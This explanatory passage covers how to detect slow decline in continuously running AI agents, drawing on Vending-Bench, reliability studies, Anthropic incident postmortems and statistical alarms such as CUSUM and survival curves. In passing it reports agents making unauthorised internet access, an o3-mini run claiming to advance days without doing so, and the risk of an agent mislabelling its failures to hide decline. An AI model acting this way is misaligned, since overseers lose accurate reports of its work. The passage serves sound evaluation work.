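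Anthropic's investigation included an informal version of a second review. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but the searches weren't independent, because Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like. Forgotten promises would also be harder to find this way, because they leave nothing in a transcript as searchable as the web addresses and commands left by unauthorised access.

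The mailbox reviews should therefore use different evidence from each other where possible. One reviewer could read the conversations while another phones a random sample of customers and asks whether the company did what it promised. The evaluator would compare the two reviewers' findings only for those customers. The calls could reveal a promise the agent made outside the mailbox, which a second reading of the same emails would miss.

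## Measuring slow decline over weeks of operation

Suppose the mailbox agent missed 50 duties last month. If the misses were spread evenly, it has a steady fault, but if 40 of them came in the last week, it is getting worse. Gradual decline is easy to overlook because the agent keeps delivering work, and it can continue for weeks before the agent uses up its error budget.

Four aspects of the work can decline separately:

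| Aspect | Example from the mailbox agent | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The digest leaves out complaints older than two days | Share of open complaints that appear in the digest |
| Depth | The agent approves refunds without opening the order | Records opened per case |
| Timeliness | Customers wait six hours for an answer instead of one | Typical and longest waits |
| Accuracy | More replies contain a wrong date or amount | Errors in a random sample of replies |

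A single quality score can hide a decline in attendance or follow-through. If an agent stops opening orders before replying, it will answer faster, and most of its replies may still be right.

The same decline can have different causes. The agent's context or stored notes may have grown until old material interferes with its work, as when the models Gamage tested broke a formatting ban more often in longer conversations. The provider may have changed the model, or the company may have changed the harness. The world may have changed, for example if the supplier redesigned its page, so the agent now reads the wrong price. Or the work may have become harder, because January brings more refund disputes than October.

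### Shops run by agents

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, an AI testing company, had models run a simulated vending machine. The model ordered stock by email, filled the machine, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. Each model made five runs of up to 2,000 messages. It had access to only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could save notes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, kept selling for an average of 102 days, o3-mini for 86 and Claude 3.5 Haiku for eight. Running out of context doesn't explain these differences well. Across nine models, the correlation between when the context filled up and when sales stopped was only 0.17. Sonnet's context filled up 51 days before its sales stopped, while Haiku's sales stopped 24 days before its context was full.

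Many runs collapsed after one misunderstanding. The agent assumed an order had arrived on the expected date, found no stock that morning, and pursued an imaginary problem instead of checking again later. In the worst o3-mini run, the model kept writing that it would advance to the next day without calling the tool to do it. It made no working tool calls for about 1,300 messages.

Average tool use fell gradually over the simulated months, but for the two best models this was largely because fewer runs were still going. A gradual decline in the average can come from runs that each stop abruptly, so evaluators should plot each run separately.

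Newer models do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. GPT-6 Astra, the leader, turns $500 into an average of $15,515.

Replacing a model with its successor can still lower performance. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, compared with $11,182 for the older Opus 5. The gap is smaller than the $2,094 margin on Opus 5's result, so it could be due to chance.

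Real shops have had mixed results. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic considered it close to success, despite some strange failures. A vending kiosk that two agents ran at the offices of The Wall Street Journal failed financially. Futurism attributes the losses to purchases such as a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, while Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its stock. The Slashdot article is mainly about a store run by Andon Labs, which was losing money fast in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a more positive account of a Stockholm café two weeks after an agent took over. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models run 15 small online businesses,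 all of which are operating at a loss so far.

Profit is weak evidence about decline. A new business may make no profit because it has no customers yet, and the reporters at the kiosk could have ruined the business even if the agent was working as well as on its first day. To detect decline, an evaluator has to measure how well the agent performs the same duty early and late in its service.

### Reliability on longer tasks

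Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied how reliability falls as tasks get longer. Their 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing would take a person anywhere from five minutes or less to two hours or more. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed attempts.

The study distinguishes pass@1, the probability that one attempt succeeds, from pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then pass^k = p^k. An agent that sends a correct digest on 98% of days therefore has a 55% chance of sending 30 correct digests in a row (0.98³⁰).

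The formula can be far off when some tasks are easier than others. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier customer service benchmark in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. The formula would give 0.61^8, or about 2%. GPT-4o must have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks, so an evaluator has to measure pass^k by repeating tasks instead of calculating it from the average success rate.

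The study proposes four measures:

| Measure | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability decay curve | Plots pass^k against task length | Single-attempt success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest |
| Variance amplification factor | Divides the variance in success on long tasks by that on short ones | 2.37 to 2.60 for the four strongest models, at most 1.26 for the others |
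| Graceful degradation score | Gives partial credit for each completed subtask, weighted by importance | Fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software, 0.80 to 0.63 in web research and 0.74 to 0.71 in document work |
| Meltdown onset point | Finds the first step at which the agent's recent tool calls become disorderly | DeepSeek V3 reached this point in 19% of its attempts at the longest tasks |

The decay curve's definition uses pass^k, but the published curves show single-attempt success, which is less strict.

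Software and document tasks probably differ so much because software tasks require more steps. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. An agent that makes an early mistake also tends to build on it. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest.

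Khanal and colleagues interpret a high variance factor as a sign of capability, but most of it follows from the success rates, so it adds little information beyond them. The variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 93.3% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones. That drop alone gives a variance ratio of 2.2, close to the published 2.49.

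The meltdown measure is even less suitable for an agent with a routine duty. It calculates the entropy of the last five tool calls:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i. The alarm threshold is 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that calls the same waiting tool forever has an entropy of zero, so the alarm would never flag it. The two models with the best scores on the longest tasks also had the most "meltdowns". The researchers attribute this to ambitious strategies that became unmanageable, but some of these alarms could reflect varied work.

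One result is relevant to whether memory problems cause decline. None of the ten models did better on long tasks when given a notepad whose contents the harness added to every prompt, and six did worse. No attempt in the study lasted longer than 70 steps. The decay curve compares different tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show what happens to an agent that does the same short task for weeks.

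Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares 15 agents on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. The agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their combined reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are among the newest models covered, were no more reliable than their predecessors on one of the two benchmarks. The tracker has no results for the GPT-6 models.

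Part of the reliability score measures whether repeated attempts have the same outcome:

Consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four out of five attempts scores 0.36 for consistency. The formula replaces an earlier one that mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so an agent that has stopped altogether would look perfectly consistent. An evaluator of a standing duty should use pass^k instead, because it counts only successes.

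### When users noticed first

In August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three infrastructure bugs. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The other two bugs, from late August, disrupted the choice of the next token, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

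Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August, because the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The decline also affected users unevenly, because a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably get the same server for the next one. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problem was visible.

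Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguished a working system from a broken one, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

Users noticed first again in spring 2026, when the cause was the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
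| Clearing old reasoning once after an hour's inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| A prompt that limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell, by 3% in one evaluation |

The second change is the most relevant to continuously running agents, which often resume after long pauses. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. A test that always starts a new session can't trigger such a bug, so an evaluator should also test sessions resumed after a long pause.

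InfoQ (2026) also reports that many of Anthropic's staff were not using the same versions as the public, and that the original evaluations were too narrow to detect the 3% drop. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version, run broad evaluations of each model for every change to the system prompt, and introduce risky changes gradually.

InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. The company could check the mailbox agent for the same loss of depth by counting how often it opens the order before it answers. The symptoms in the audit match those in Anthropic's account, though that account doesn't confirm everything Laurenzo found.

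### Rerunning the same tasks

Fixed reference tasks, rerun on a schedule, can show whether the model or harness has changed. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day. They came from a pool of 2,336 exam and maths questions. Opus had answered about 97% of the pool either correctly all four times or wrongly all four times, which made those questions useless for detecting small changes.

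Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The decline isn't statistically significant, but the test could reliably detect only a change of about 6.6 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a fall like the 3% Anthropic found in its own evaluation.

Output length was a more sensitive signal than accuracy. When NinjaHawk deliberately lowered the reasoning effort from high to medium, accuracy fell by 4.2 points (standard error 3.9), while output tokens fell by 26%. Replacing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 also made no clear difference to accuracy but reduced output by about 23%. The company should therefore record tokens, tool calls and running time along with the score. A change in any of these is a reason to look more closely, though it isn't necessarily a decline.

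Selecting questions that a model sometimes gets wrong also selects faulty questions. Of the 80 questions NinjaHawk reviewed, eight seemed to have wrong answer keys and about 30 were ambiguous. NinjaHawk documented these problems but kept the panel unchanged, because removing questions halfway through would have altered the measurement.

For the mailbox agent, the evaluator can save 100 old messages together with the order records and supplier page from the same day. The agent handles them twice, once with empty memory and once with a copy of its current memory. The evaluator then deletes the copy so that the agent doesn't learn the test. Comparing these results with recent work helps to identify the cause of a decline:

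| Test | Memory has grown | Model or harness has changed | World has changed | Work has become harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved messages, empty memory | Steady | Worse | Steady | Steady |
| Saved messages, current memory | Worse | Worse | Steady | Steady |
| New messages, compared within each type | Worse | Worse | Worse | Steady |
| All new messages together | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |

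The table is for declines with a single cause. If several changes overlap, as they did at Anthropic, the evaluator has to undo them one at a time.

### A cumulative sum chart

The evaluator also needs an alarm for decline in the agent's real work. Suppose the agent normally misses 2% of its duties, and the company wants to know if the rate rises to 6%. If the agent has only 50 duties a week, a weekly percentage is too noisy, because one miss is normal and three could be bad luck. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the evidence from every duty.

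For each duty, the evaluator compares how probable the result would be at the two rates. A miss is three times as probable at 6% as at 2%. A success is slightly less probable, 0.94 ÷ 0.98, or 0.96 times. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into points that can be added:

- A miss adds ln(0.06 ÷ 0.02) = ln 3, or about 1.10.
- A success subtracts about 0.042, because ln(0.94 ÷ 0.98) = −0.042.

The chart starts at zero and never goes below it:

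Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ)

Here xₙ is the score for the latest duty. Without the floor at zero, a good first year would push the running total so far below zero that a later decline would take months to show.

At a miss rate of 2%, the score falls by 0.019 per duty on average, so the chart stays near zero most of the time. At 6%, it rises on average by:

0.06 × 1.099 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267

With an alarm threshold of 4, detection therefore takes about 4 ÷ 0.0267 = 150 duties. The average is closer to 130 when the calculation includes the floor, which stops early successes from pulling the score below zero.

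A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table gives approximate averages for a chart that starts at zero.

| Threshold | Duties until detection at 6% | Duties until a false alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 130 | 4,400 |
| 5 | 170 | 12,700 |

If the agent receives 600 messages a month, a threshold of 4 detects the rise in about a week and causes a false alarm roughly every seven months. With only 40 promises a month, detection would take more than three months, so the company should review each broken promise instead of waiting for the chart. With 96 mailbox checks a day, the same threshold causes a false alarm about every 46 days, which is too often, so a threshold of 5 is more suitable.

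The chart is poor at detecting declines smaller than the one it was designed for. Below a miss rate of about 3.7%, successes subtract more than misses add, so an agent that slipped from 2% to 3% could go a long time without an alarm. If the company cares about that difference, it has to calculate new scores for 3% and accept slower detection.

### False alarms from outages and harder work

The calculation assumes that misses are independent. Four misses in a row bring the score to 4.4, so a one-hour mailbox outage would set off the alarm even if the agent worked perfectly before and after. The heartbeat monitor already detects outages, so the evaluator can count each outage as a single miss on this chart and still count every miss in the attendance rate.

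A change in workload can also look like a decline. Suppose the agent misses 1% of simple messages and 11% of complicated ones. If 10% of messages are complicated, its overall miss rate is 2%. If a sale raises that share to 50%, the miss rate becomes 6%, even though the agent handles both kinds as well as before.

The evaluator can correct for this by scoring each kind of message separately. To detect a tripling of either miss rate, the evaluator adds ln 3 for each miss. For a successful answer, it subtracts 0.02 if the message was simple and 0.28 if it was complicated, because at the tripled rate the agent would miss a third of the complicated messages. A busy week with the usual miss rate for each kind then no longer pushes the score up.

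The evaluator should sort the messages by features known before the agent handled them, such as the number of orders involved. If the agent decides which messages are complicated, it may apply that label to the ones it failed to answer, and correcting for complexity would then hide a real decline.

An alarm may go off because the work has become harder, through no fault of the agent. In that case, customers are still waiting for more answers than before, and the company may need to add staff or restrict what the agent handles.

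### Agents still working when a study ends

An evaluator may want to know how long agents usually run before their first serious failure, such as a whole day without a mailbox check. Some agents will not have failed by the end of the study, so their time to first failure will be unknown.

Vending-Bench lists 67 days until sales stopped for a human player, compared with 86 for o3-mini. But the human was still selling when the session ended, so the 67 is a censored observation, meaning that the correct figure is "more than 67 days".

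A Kaplan–Meier survival curve uses these incomplete observations without guessing when the failure would have come. At each failure, it multiplies the share of agents that have survived so far by the share that survives this moment:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) over all failure times up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of agents that fail at that time, and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before it. Suppose a company tests ten copies of the mailbox agent for up to 60 days:

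| Day | What happens | Copies under observation | Estimated share without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One copy fails | 10 | 90% |
| 20 | One copy fails | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 25 | Three working copies reach the end of their planned test | 8 | 80% |
| 40 | One copy fails | 5 | 80% × 4/5 = 64% |
| 60 | The study ends with four working copies | 4 | 64% |

Averaging only the three known failure times gives 23 days, which is far too low because it ignores the seven copies that had not failed when last observed. Sixty-day survival would be 40% if the three copies that left on day 25 were counted as failures, and 70% if they were assumed to have lasted. The curve never falls to half, so the study can't give a median time to failure, though it is probably more than 60 days. With ten copies, the 64% estimate is compatible with a true share between about 23% and 87%. Repeated runs of the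 same agent differed widely in ReLiveGym, so one long run would be a poor substitute for these ten copies.

The method works only if agents leave the study for reasons unrelated to how close they are to failing. If staff withdraw copies that have started to look unreliable, the agent will seem more durable than it is. Vending-Bench's limit of 2,000 messages causes a related problem, because an agent that does more work each day reaches the limit after fewer simulated days. In a trial run of Khanal and colleagues' study, three models used up their daily quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones. The missing attempts raised the models' apparent success rates by up to 15%.

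A survival curve for the first failure also ignores recovery. In one Vending-Bench run, an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, noticed more than 800 messages later that its goods had arrived, and started selling again. The company should therefore record both when the mailbox agent stops working and when it resumes, since customers can tolerate a one-day gap much better than one that lasts until somebody restarts the agent.
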